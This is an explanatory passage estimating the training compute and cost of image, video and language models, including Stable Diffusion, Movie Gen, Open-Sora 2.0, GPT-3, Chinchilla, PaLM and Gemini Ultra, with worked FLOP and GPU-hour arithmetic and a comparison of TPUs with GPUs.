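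The resulting model is about as good as early versions of Stable Diffusion. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches the objects, colours and positions in the prompt, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.50 for 2.1. Its FID was slightly worse than version 1.5's.

Sehwag and colleagues used an existing autoencoder and text encoder, and some captions that LLaVA had generated. The training data included 15 million synthetic pictures, some of them from Stable Diffusion, the model they were undercutting on cost. The synthetic pictures hardly changed the FID, but they helped in a comparison judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On one set of prompts, the model trained with them won 63% of the comparisons and the model trained without them won 21%.

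The $1,890 also excludes the cost of computing the latents and text embeddings. The authors regard this as a one-time cost to spread over many training runs. That is reasonable for a laboratory that trains many models on the same pictures, but someone training only one model would pay it in full. If the fixed networks needed as much computation as Stable Diffusion's, running them once on 37 million pictures at 512 pixels would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, adding roughly a quarter to the total.

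### Is it 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion?

Sehwag and colleagues say that their model, which cost $1,890 to train, was 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion. That puts the older run at about $223,000, far below Mostaque's $600,000. Both figures are for the same number of GPU-hours, but Sehwag and colleagues price an A100 at $1.50 an hour, while Mostaque's figure works out to $4 an hour.

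The ratio of 118 does not depend on that choice because it compares machine time, 781.2 days on eight A100s against 6.6. The actual run used H100s, but the paper reports that these were 2.5 times faster and prices them 2.5 times higher, so the two differences cancel out. Dividing Mostaque's $600,000 by $1,890 gives 317 instead, which is 2.7 times higher only because the two figures use different hourly prices.

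Using one price for all four models removes this problem:

| Model | Published cost | Price per A100-hour | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | $600,000 | $4.00 | 150,000 | $300,000 |
| MosaicML's Stable Diffusion 2 | under $42,000 | $2.00 | 21,000 | $42,000 |
| PixArt-α | $28,400 | $1.57 | 18,100 (converted) | $36,000 |
| Micro-budget model | $1,890 | $1.50 | 1,270 (equivalent) | $2,500 |

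The factor of 118 also combines two kinds of saving. By the direct count, training Stable Diffusion's U-Net took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, only 12 times as much as the micro-budget model. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from differences in useful work per GPU-hour. The original run used its GPUs inefficiently and ran the fixed networks alongside the U-Net, while Sehwag and colleagues ran them beforehand and did not count that compute. The algorithmic progress here, meaning fewer operations for similar quality, is therefore closer to 12-fold than 118-fold.

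### Stable Diffusion 3: two figures that do not match

Stability AI, by contrast, increased its training compute with Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version has 8 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's database gives the same figure for the original Stable Diffusion, but by the direct count the new model took 5 to 12 times as much compute as the original.

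Some accounts put the cost of Stable Diffusion 3 at about $10 million. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^22 FLOP takes about 111,000 A100-hours, which cost about $220,000 at $2 an hour or $450,000 at $4. Even at $4, $10 million would buy 2.5 million A100-hours, enough for about 10^24 FLOP, so the $10 million and 5 × 10^22 FLOP figures cannot describe the same work.

The compute figure is the narrower one. It comes from a scaling study in which Esser and colleagues trained models of several sizes for 500,000 steps, using 4,096 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels at each step. They then trained the largest model further at higher resolutions, up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A picture of that size has 16 times as many tokens, so training on about 130 million such pictures would double the total compute. Epoch AI describes the reported compute as less than 10^23 FLOP, which allows for some of this further training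 but not for a twentyfold increase.

If the $10 million is right, it must cover much more than the final run. Esser and colleagues chose their training method by comparing 61 versions of it on two datasets, which took 122 training runs, all much smaller than the final one. They also trained the smaller models of the scaling study, several alternative networks and a set of video models. They used another model to generate new captions for the pictures, and these made up half of the captions in training. The total may also include salaries or idle GPUs. Stability AI's AWS bill for August 2023 was $7 million, so $10 million would have paid for its whole cluster for about six weeks.

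### Movie Gen and the cost of video

*Movie Gen* (2024) describes a 30-billion-parameter video generator that Meta trained on up to 6,144 H100s. That is 24 times as many GPUs as the original Stable Diffusion run used, and each is about three times as fast.

Video takes a lot of compute because a clip contains so many tokens. Movie Gen's autoencoder shrinks the height, width and duration of a video by a factor of 8 each, and the transformer then groups the result into 2 × 2 patches. A 768 × 768 pixel image becomes 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens. A 16-second clip of 256 frames becomes 32 such grids, or 73,728 tokens.

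Attention adds to this, because its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. A clip with 32 times as many tokens as a picture needs about 1,000 times as much. Language models halve this computation because each token attends only to earlier ones. In a video model, tokens also attend to later frames, so the attention term doubles from 6 × S × d × L to 12 × S × d × L operations per token. With Movie Gen's 48 layers and width of 6,144, this is 2.6 × 10^11 for the longest clips. The parameters account for only 1.8 × 10^11, so 6ND alone would miss more than half of the computation.

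Meta does not state a total number of operations alongside these details, but it lists how many samples it used at each stage. Adding the attention term to 6ND gives:

| Stage | Tokens per sample | Samples | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 256 pixels | 256 | 1.94 billion | 9 × 10^22 |
| Mainly video, 256 pixels | up to 8,192 | 395 million | 7 × 10^23 |
| Mainly video, 768 pixels | up to 73,728 | 74 million | 2.4 × 10^24 |

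The last stage uses only 3% of the samples but about three quarters of the operations. This is why Meta, like the developers of the cheap image models, began with small images. Starting with video gave clearly worse results for the same number of GPU-hours.

The sum for Movie Gen is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate of slightly under 10^25. The sum leaves out fine-tuning and two other models, a 7-billion-parameter one that enlarges the finished video and a 13-billion-parameter one that adds sound. Including these probably would not triple the total, and some clips were shorter than the table assumes, which would lower it. For the main model, 3 × 10^24 looks like the better estimate.

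At 40% utilisation, that would take 2.2 million H100-hours, or 15 days on the full cluster. It would cost about $6 million at the October 2026 rental rate of $2.74, or $19 million if the run used 10^25 FLOP. Meta used its own servers, so its amortised cost was probably lower, but these estimates exclude the cost of preparing the data. Meta's strictest filters kept less than 1% of the original videos, and people chose and captioned the fine-tuning clips by hand.

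### Open-Sora 2.0: a video model for $200,000

Five months later, the company HPC-AI Tech presented a much cheaper video generator in *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025). One full training run took 4,160 GPU-days on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $199,600. HPC-AI Tech reports utilisation of up to 38%, so the run used at most about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, around 4% of the count for Movie Gen.

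Most of the saving came from training less on long, high-resolution clips. Training on a 129-frame video was 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256, although the larger video has only nine times as many tokens. HPC-AI Tech therefore spent 63% of its GPU time at 256 pixels, where the model learned how things move, and used only 5 million clips for the high-resolution stage. That stage mainly taught the model to animate a given image, which was easier than generating a high-resolution video from text alone.

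In normal use, the first frame comes from Flux, an image generator with 11 billion parameters by Black Forest Labs. Open-Sora 2.0's training also started from Flux's parameters. The $199,600 excludes the cost of training Flux, the borrowed text encoders, and the autoencoder from Tencent's HunyuanVideo. It also excludes experiments, including an attempt to reduce tokens further. In that attempt, a new autoencoder cut a five-second clip from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and made training about five times faster, but the video model did not finish adapting to it and gave worse results.

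HPC-AI Tech says that its model cost a fifth to a tenth as much as Movie Gen and Step-Video-T2V, another large video model. That would put Movie Gen's cost at $1 million to $2 million, which is too low. Even at peak speed, Movie Gen's 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 890,000 H100-hours, or $1.8 million at $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation, Movie Gen would have cost more than 20 times as much as HPC-AI Tech's model.

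Open-Sora 2.0 is not equivalent to Movie Gen, though. It makes clips of up to five seconds, while Movie Gen makes 16-second clips and can enlarge them to full HD. Ten professional evaluators compared Open-Sora 2.0 with several competitors on 100 prompts and often preferred it, but the test did not include Movie Gen.

### Sora and Veo: estimates from quality

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it labels all three "speculative" and gives no specific numbers. Epoch reasoned that Sora and Veo 2 produce better video than Movie Gen, that Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and that OpenAI and Google had the hardware for a larger training run. It relied on this comparison because the developers have not published enough to count operations or GPU-hours, and video models have no standard benchmark like those Epoch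 uses to estimate compute for language models.

This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the figure for Movie Gen. If Movie Gen took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a rival could have used three times as much and still been below 10^25. The ranking is not entirely clear either. Epoch relies on leaderboards and user preference tests, while Meta reported that Movie Gen beat Sora on overall quality. Meta had no access to Sora, so it compared the 158 videos on OpenAI's website with the best of five attempts by its own model.

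Quality is also a weak guide to compute. On VBench, an automatic test of video quality, Open-Sora 2.0 came within 0.69% of Sora. If Sora took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Open-Sora 2.0 used less than a seventieth as much, not counting the compute used to train Flux.

Epoch could not rule out that two other video models, Kling and Seedance, also exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It found no image generator that it believed had used that much training compute. Recraft V3 was one of the highest-ranked image generators in mid-2025, but Epoch thought its developer was unlikely to have the resources for such a training run.

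## GPT-3: computing the cost from the size of the model

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in May 2020. It can translate, answer questions or write short articles after reading only a few examples of the task. OpenAI sold access to the model and kept the parameters private. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the model's size and the amount of training data, but not the training cost. Outsiders can estimate the cost from those two figures. The best-known estimate, $4.6 million, came from a cloud company.

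### Counting the operations

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the training compute was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for training GPT-3 in an appendix. They used the same rule with the exact parameter count, 174.6 billion, so the agreement with the estimate here confirms the arithmetic but not the rule.

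The rule works well for GPT-3. It leaves out part of the attention mechanism, but GPT-3 processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time and represents each token with 12,288 numbers, so the omitted operations would add at most 1.4%. The rule also wrongly counts the embeddings, but they hold under 1% of the parameters. The 300 billion training tokens already include repeats. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but through less than half of the largest dataset, a collection of filtered web pages.

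### From operations to GPU-hours

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The number of GPU-hours depends on how fast those chips ran. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google and Berkeley, reports the speed that OpenAI gave them. Each V100 averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 20% of its peak of 125 trillion, which is low by later standards.

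3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 24.6 trillion FLOP/s = 1.28 × 10^10 seconds, or 3.55 million GPU-hours

This is about 405 years on one GPU. Patterson and colleagues list the run as 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs, but OpenAI reported neither number. They took the GPU count from an NVIDIA press release and used it to calculate the number of days.

Using measured speed makes a large difference. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, bases its estimate for GPT-3 on V100s running at peak speed, 130 trillion FLOP/s for the fastest version. That gives only 671,000 GPU-hours and 189 megawatt-hours of electricity. Patterson and colleagues, using OpenAI's measurements of speed and power, got 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much. Even that much electricity would cost only about $130,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

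### The $4.6 million estimate

Chuan Li, the chief science officer of the cloud provider Lambda, made the $4.6 million estimate before OpenAI's measured speed was public. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, started from the published 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and assumed 28 trillion FLOP/s per V100:

- 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ 28 trillion = 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or 355 GPU-years
- 355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $4.66 million, which Li gave as $4.6 million

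The 28 trillion is the V100's theoretical speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, doubled for 16-bit numbers. Li left out the tensor cores, doubting that real programs would gain their full speedup, and the time chips spend waiting. The first omission lowered the assumed speed and the second raised it, and it turned out to be only 14% too high. At OpenAI's measured speed and the same price, the cost is $5.3 million.

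The $1.50 was Lambda's own price, and Li described it as the lowest rate available for a three-year reservation. Someone renting GPUs for a single run might have paid much more. According to TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, an Amazon server with eight V100s cost $10 to $30 an hour depending on the plan, or $1.25 to $3.75 per GPU. The cost in dollars then varies as follows:

| Assumed speed per V100 (FLOP/s) | GPU-hours | At $1.25 | At $1.50 | At $3.75 |
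|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 trillion (full peak) | 0.67 million | $0.8 million | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 37.5 trillion (30% utilisation) | 2.33 million | $2.9 million | $3.5 million | $8.7 million |
| 28 trillion (Li's assumption) | 3.12 million | $3.9 million | $4.7 million | $11.7 million |
| 24.6 trillion (measured) | 3.55 million | $4.4 million | $5.3 million | $13.3 million |

The top row is unrealistic. In the bottom row, where the speed is known, the price alone still makes the estimates differ by a factor of three.

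Li told TechTalks that the calculation was "extremely simplified" and that the real run would cost more, because GPUs in a cluster lose time communicating with each other. The $4.6 million is therefore a rough price for repeating the run on one low-cost cloud provider.

### What OpenAI may have paid

OpenAI's actual bill is unknown. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and supplied the cluster, so OpenAI may not have paid public cloud prices.

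The amortised cost was probably around half of the rental estimate. According to TechTalks, an NVIDIA server with eight V100s cost about $130,000. Adding the 23% that Cottier and colleagues include for the network brings this to $20,000 per GPU. By their formula, 3.55 million GPU-hours would use up $2.6 million of the hardware's value, or less if the chips were no longer new. Buying all 10,000 GPUs, if there were that many, would have cost $200 million.

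None of these figures includes the rest of the development work. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, which together took 14% as much compute as the large one. Applying the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from Cottier and colleagues to $5.3 million gives a total computing cost of $6.4 million to $21 million. TechTalks estimated $11.5 million to $27.6 million by adding experiments that cost 1.5 to 5 times as much as the final run. Both ranges exclude salaries.

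A bug left some of the test questions in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that retraining the model was not feasible because of the cost. They instead estimated the effect on the scores and left out several tests.

The same number of operations is much cheaper now. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 rate of $2.74 per H100-hour, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $600,000, the same as Mostaque's figure for Stable Diffusion.

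### Why OpenAI trained such a large model

OpenAI had evidence that a larger model would be better before it trained one. Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom also worked on GPT-3, had trained many small language models and measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters N, the amount of data D or the compute C. Each curve was a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Such regularities are called scaling laws:

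- loss ∝ N^(−0.076), if data and training time are plentiful
- loss ∝ D^(−0.095), if the model is large enough
- loss ∝ C^(−0.050), if the compute is well divided between the two

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. These gains are small but predictable, so a developer can fit a curve to the results of cheap training runs and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

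Relying on the prediction was still risky, because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has over 100 times as many. It was also unclear whether a lower loss would make the model more useful. Doubling the size of a model had recently added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and other researchers had concluded from this that further scaling was the wrong path. GPT-3 scored 76% on that test, 8 points above the previous best, and 86% when it first saw a few examples. Brown and colleagues also found that the loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

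Scaling laws also guided how OpenAI divided its compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the part of the loss due to too few training steps shrinks quickly (exponent 0.76), while the part due to too few parameters shrinks slowly (0.076). Because a little more training removes much of the first part, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. By their fit, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model over five times larger but use less than twice as much data.

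OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training it on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Other developers followed it too, training larger models on about as many tokens as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed that these models were too large for their training budgets. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), they trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of different sizes at each level, with larger models seeing fewer tokens. At every level, the loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum and then rose again. The way this minimum shifted with compute showed that N and D should each grow roughly as the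 square root of C. The other two methods gave similar results.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best if it reaches its lowest value near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and taken the losses for shorter runs from partway through. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Long training therefore seemed more necessary at small budgets than it was, and the need for data appeared to grow slowly as budgets increased. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

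To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. A gain of 7.6 points over Gopher from a model a quarter of the size is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute, although Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the method for updating parameters) and the comparison covers only one pair of large models.

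Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, 12 to 14 times as many as GPT-3 did. Training on that many would also have taken 12 to 14 times the compute.

### Splitting a fixed budget

The Chinchilla result is usually summed up as 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio comes from the estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues give for models of different sizes, such as 20.2 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion tokens for 10 billion. A formula that they fitted to their results helps to explain why the ratio hardly changes with size:

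loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. With 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, this simplifies to

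D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The budget cancels out, so the best ratio is the same for small and large runs. The ratio depends on the fitted values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α is about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 × A.

GPT-3's training budget was 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Setting D = 20N in the 6ND rule gives C = 120 × N². For that budget, N is the square root of 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ 120, or 51 billion parameters, and D is 1.02 trillion tokens. For the same money, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third as large on over three times as much text, but it would have needed more text than the roughly 500 billion tokens in its datasets.

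By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach GPT-3's loss with about a third of GPT-3's compute. The formula gives a smaller optimal model than the 20-to-1 rule does, with 40 billion parameters instead of 67 billion for Gopher's compute budget.

The best number of tokens per parameter can vary with the quality of the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which it was lower for higher-quality data.

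### Why developers now go far beyond 20 tokens

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token takes about 2 × N operations to process, so a smaller model is cheaper for as long as it is in service. Here are three ways to spend GPT-3's training budget:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per token in use |
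|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (GPT-3) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 350 billion |
| 20 | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 102 billion |
| 200 | 16 billion | 3.2 trillion | 32 billion |

By the rule, the third model would be somewhat worse than the second, but over 10 trillion tokens of use it would save 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train it. It also needs less hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 32 gigabytes, while GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and fills 11 V100s with 32 gigabytes each.

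Running a popular model can easily cost more than training it. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running models already made up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work in 2019. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about ten times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and they still performed very well, according to *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024). The paper's preliminary results suggest that performance depends mostly on total compute, however a developer divides it between model size and training tokens. That cannot hold for extreme splits, as Gopher and Chinchilla show, but if it is roughly true over a wide range, a developer loses little performance by training a smaller model on more tokens.

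## PaLM and Gemini: training on TPUs

Stable Diffusion, GPT-3 and Movie Gen were all trained on NVIDIA GPUs, but Google trains its largest models on chips it designs itself, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Its best-documented training run produced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, presented in April 2022. Google published the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip-hours, so outsiders can check the two methods of estimating compute against each other. Much less is public about Gemini Ultra, which followed in December 2023 and probably took about 20 times as much compute. Costs are harder to estimate for TPUs than for GPUs because Google pays to have its chips made and, until recently, did not sell them.

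### How a TPU differs from a GPU

A GPU is a general parallel processor to which NVIDIA later added circuits for multiplying matrices. In a TPU, those circuits are the main part of the chip. In a set of slides, Google engineer Norm Jouppi dates the start of the TPU project to late 2013. The first version could only run models that had already been trained. A year later, the team realised that a lack of training capacity was holding Google back, but people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build.

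The core of a TPU is the matrix unit, a square grid of circuits known as a systolic array. In the usual design, each cell of the grid holds one parameter. Input numbers enter at one edge and move across the grid, one cell per clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The finished sums come out at the bottom. Because the running sums move directly from cell to cell, the chip does not have to store them in memory and fetch them again, and the cells need no complex control logic.

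Google trained PaLM on the TPU v4, which has eight matrix units of 128 by 128 cells and runs at 1.05 billion ticks per second. Its peak speed follows from these numbers:

8 × 128 × 128 cells × 2 operations × 1.05 billion = 275 trillion FLOP/s

This is 12% below the A100's 312 trillion. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares the two chips. The TPU uses each input 128 times after reading it once. The A100 multiplies blocks of 4 by 4 numbers, so it uses each input only four times and has to read from on-chip memory more often. The A100 can also run 3,456 threads (separate streams of instructions) at once, while the TPU v4 runs two. Supporting so many threads takes about 100 times as much register memory, the fast storage beside the arithmetic circuits. Jouppi and colleagues suspect that these differences help explain why the A100 drew 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power in their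 tests, but they could not prove it. The TPU's 128 by 128 grid also has a drawback, since a smaller matrix leaves some cells idle.

The other big difference is how the chips connect. Every TPU since 2017 has had a built-in router that sends data directly to neighbouring chips. A TPU v4 has six neighbours, one in each direction of a three-dimensional grid, and the links at each edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite side. A rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and 64 racks make a pod of 4,096. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the cubes, so Google can combine any free cubes in the pod and leave out faulty ones. The optical parts make up less than 5% of the system's cost. NVIDIA's direct links joined only four to eight GPUs at the time, and larger clusters needed a separate network between servers.

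### Data parallelism and tensor parallelism

PaLM does not fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 1.08 terabytes, and a TPU v4 has about 34 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 32 chips. Training also needs memory for the gradients, which the backward pass computes for each parameter.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch to compute gradients. The groups then average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The chips exchange one number per parameter at each step, however many tokens the batch contains.

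Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across several chips. Suppose four chips share two successive matrices. Each chip holds a quarter of the first matrix's columns and uses the full input to calculate a quarter of the output. It also holds the matching quarter of the second matrix's rows, so it can continue without the other chips' results. Its result is a full-length list of numbers, but each number is only part of the final sum. The chips have to add their four lists before the next part of the model can start.

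Tensor parallelism causes far more traffic than averaging gradients. In a standard transformer of width d with L layers, the chips combine about four lists of d numbers per layer for every token, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For T tokens, that is 4 × L × d × T numbers. There are only 12 × L × d² gradients, one for each parameter, so tensor parallelism combines T/(3d) times as many numbers. For a model as wide as GPT-3 (12,288) that processes two million tokens per step, that is about 54 times as many. The chips also have to wait for these exchanges in every layer, whereas they need the averaged gradients only once per step.

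The usual solution is to use tensor parallelism among closely connected chips and data parallelism over longer distances. According to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), Google used both methods inside each of two pods and only data parallelism between them. PaLM's training used 3,072 chips in each pod. Analytics India Magazine reported that the pods exchanged gradients over Google's data-centre network.

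At 16 bits per gradient, each pod had to send about 350 megabytes per chip at every step. A step of four million tokens would have taken about 17 seconds at PaLM's reported speed, so the traffic would have averaged 21 megabytes per second per chip, less than a thousandth of what one of the chip's six direct links can carry. The traffic came in bursts, but the pods clearly needed much less bandwidth between them than inside them.

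*Gemma* (2024), Google's paper on a family of small open models, reports that the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4,096 chips in 16 pods. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, with each copy split across 16 chips. The 256 copies averaged their gradients at every step. The 2-billion-parameter version was small enough for Google to use data parallelism alone within each pod.

How work is divided among chips can change training speed considerably on the same hardware. Jouppi and colleagues tested GPT-3's training on 512 TPUs, starting from an expert's setup that split each matrix over 64 chips. An automatic search found a setup that was 1.2 times as fast. It split each matrix over only eight chips, used four copies of the model and relied more on pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different chips. For another language model, the search found a setup 2.3 times as fast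 as a novice's.

### How many operations PaLM took

PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). By the 6ND rule, its training compute was

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training PaLM took eight times as much compute as training GPT-3. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, even fewer than GPT-3's 1.7. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result only days before Google presented PaLM, too late to change the run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.

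Google reported a utilisation of 46.2% for PaLM. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* compares this with earlier runs:

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 A100 | 30% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |

PaLM's lead is partly due to its design. A standard transformer layer runs attention and then a block of matrix multiplications called the feedforward layer. PaLM runs the two in parallel, which is faster on TPUs, so Google warns that the figures are not directly comparable. But the TPU v4 also reached 44% to 56% with standard transformers, so the design cannot explain the whole lead. Those tests used at most 2,048 chips and artificial data, and Google published them to promote its cloud service.

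Narang and Chowdhery give a higher figure of 57.8% for hardware utilisation. The backward pass needs many intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the chips discard some and recalculate them later. Hardware utilisation counts this repeated arithmetic, while MFU leaves it out because it isn't needed to train the model. The ratio of 57.8 to 46.2 means PaLM's chips did about 25% more arithmetic than the 6ND rule counts.

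### The gap between 46% and 30%

The chip-hours imply a much lower utilisation. In an online discussion, Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, quotes them from the PaLM paper: 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". The calculation is

- 6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336 = 8.4 million chip-hours
- 8.4 million × 3,600 seconds × 275 trillion FLOP/s = 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed
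- 2.5 × 10^24 ÷ 8.3 × 10^24 = 30%

At 46.2% utilization, the run should have taken only 5.5 million chip-hours. The 46.2% describes the speed of the chips while training was going well, and the 30% is an average over all the time that Google reserved them. Downtime lowers only the average, as do repeated steps, which use chip time without adding to the 780 billion tokens.

These losses must have been large. A later Google paper reports that the company's biggest job before Gemini spent 85% of its time on useful new steps. If the same were true of PaLM, its average would still have been 39%. The 336 hours on a single pod do not explain the difference either, since leaving them out raises the average only to 35%. Some of the run was probably slower than the reported speed.

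The same arithmetic casts doubt on Jouppi and colleagues' statement that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak performance for 50 days. At that rate, 6,144 chips would have done 4.2 × 10^24 operations, but training PaLM took about 3.2 × 10^24, including the repeated arithmetic. The 50-day average could be 57.8% only if about a quarter of the chips' work went into steps that Google discarded.

The gap matters for models whose size is secret. An estimate based only on PaLM's chip-hours and its 46.2% utilisation would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% too high.

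### Gemini Ultra

Gemini Ultra was the largest of Google's first Gemini models, which process text, images, sound and video. It scored 90.0% on MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla had reached 67.6%, although Google used more elaborate prompting. Google has not disclosed the training compute. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and what is known about the hardware, and rates the estimate as low-precision.

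*Gemini* (2023), Google's paper on the models, describes the hardware only in general terms. Google used a large number of TPU v4 chips in several data centres, in pods of 4,096. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 126 million chip-hours, which is three and a half years on one full pod or about four months on ten.

Google divided the work as it had for PaLM, splitting the model within pods and using data parallelism between them. Training was synchronous, so all the pods finished a step and exchanged gradients before any began the next. This worked even between data centres because exchanging gradients causes comparatively little traffic. Google also raised the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97% by keeping spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, so that a job could restart quickly from them after a hardware failure.

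The paper also reports that Google used the method of Hoffmann and colleagues to choose the number of training tokens for its largest models, which gives a hint about Gemini Ultra's size. If Ultra was a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would correspond to about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Both assumptions are guesses, and the best ratio can vary with the data.

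Google also trained the later Gemini 2.5 family in more than one data centre, on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

### What the chips cost Google

Published estimates of the cost of training Gemini Ultra range from $30 million to $192 million. The higher estimate comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as cited in Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*, and uses cloud rental prices. The lower estimate, from Cottier and colleagues, is the amortised cost, including electricity. For 126 million chip-hours, the higher estimate works out to $1.52 per chip-hour and the lower to $0.24.

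Cloud prices include the provider's margin, which Google does not pay on its own chips. It pays to design, make and run them. Since TPUs were not for sale, Cottier and colleagues had no purchase price to work with, so they made two estimates for the TPU v4:

- **$2,203**, the manufacturing cost. They started from the cost of making an H100 system and scaled it down for the TPU's lower speed, then partly back up for its earlier date, because the same performance cost more to build then. This is probably too low, because it leaves out research and the work that Google shares with the chip company Broadcom, and because Google made fewer chips than NVIDIA.
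- **$12,119**, the price of a GPU with similar performance. This is probably too high, because it includes NVIDIA's markup.

They used a value in between, $5,176, which becomes about $10,400 per chip with their allowances for the server and network. If the chips had been available for two years when training began, they would have lost almost half their value. The amortisation formula then gives about $25 million for 126 million chip-hours. Electricity would add a few million dollars, bringing the total close to the published $30 million.

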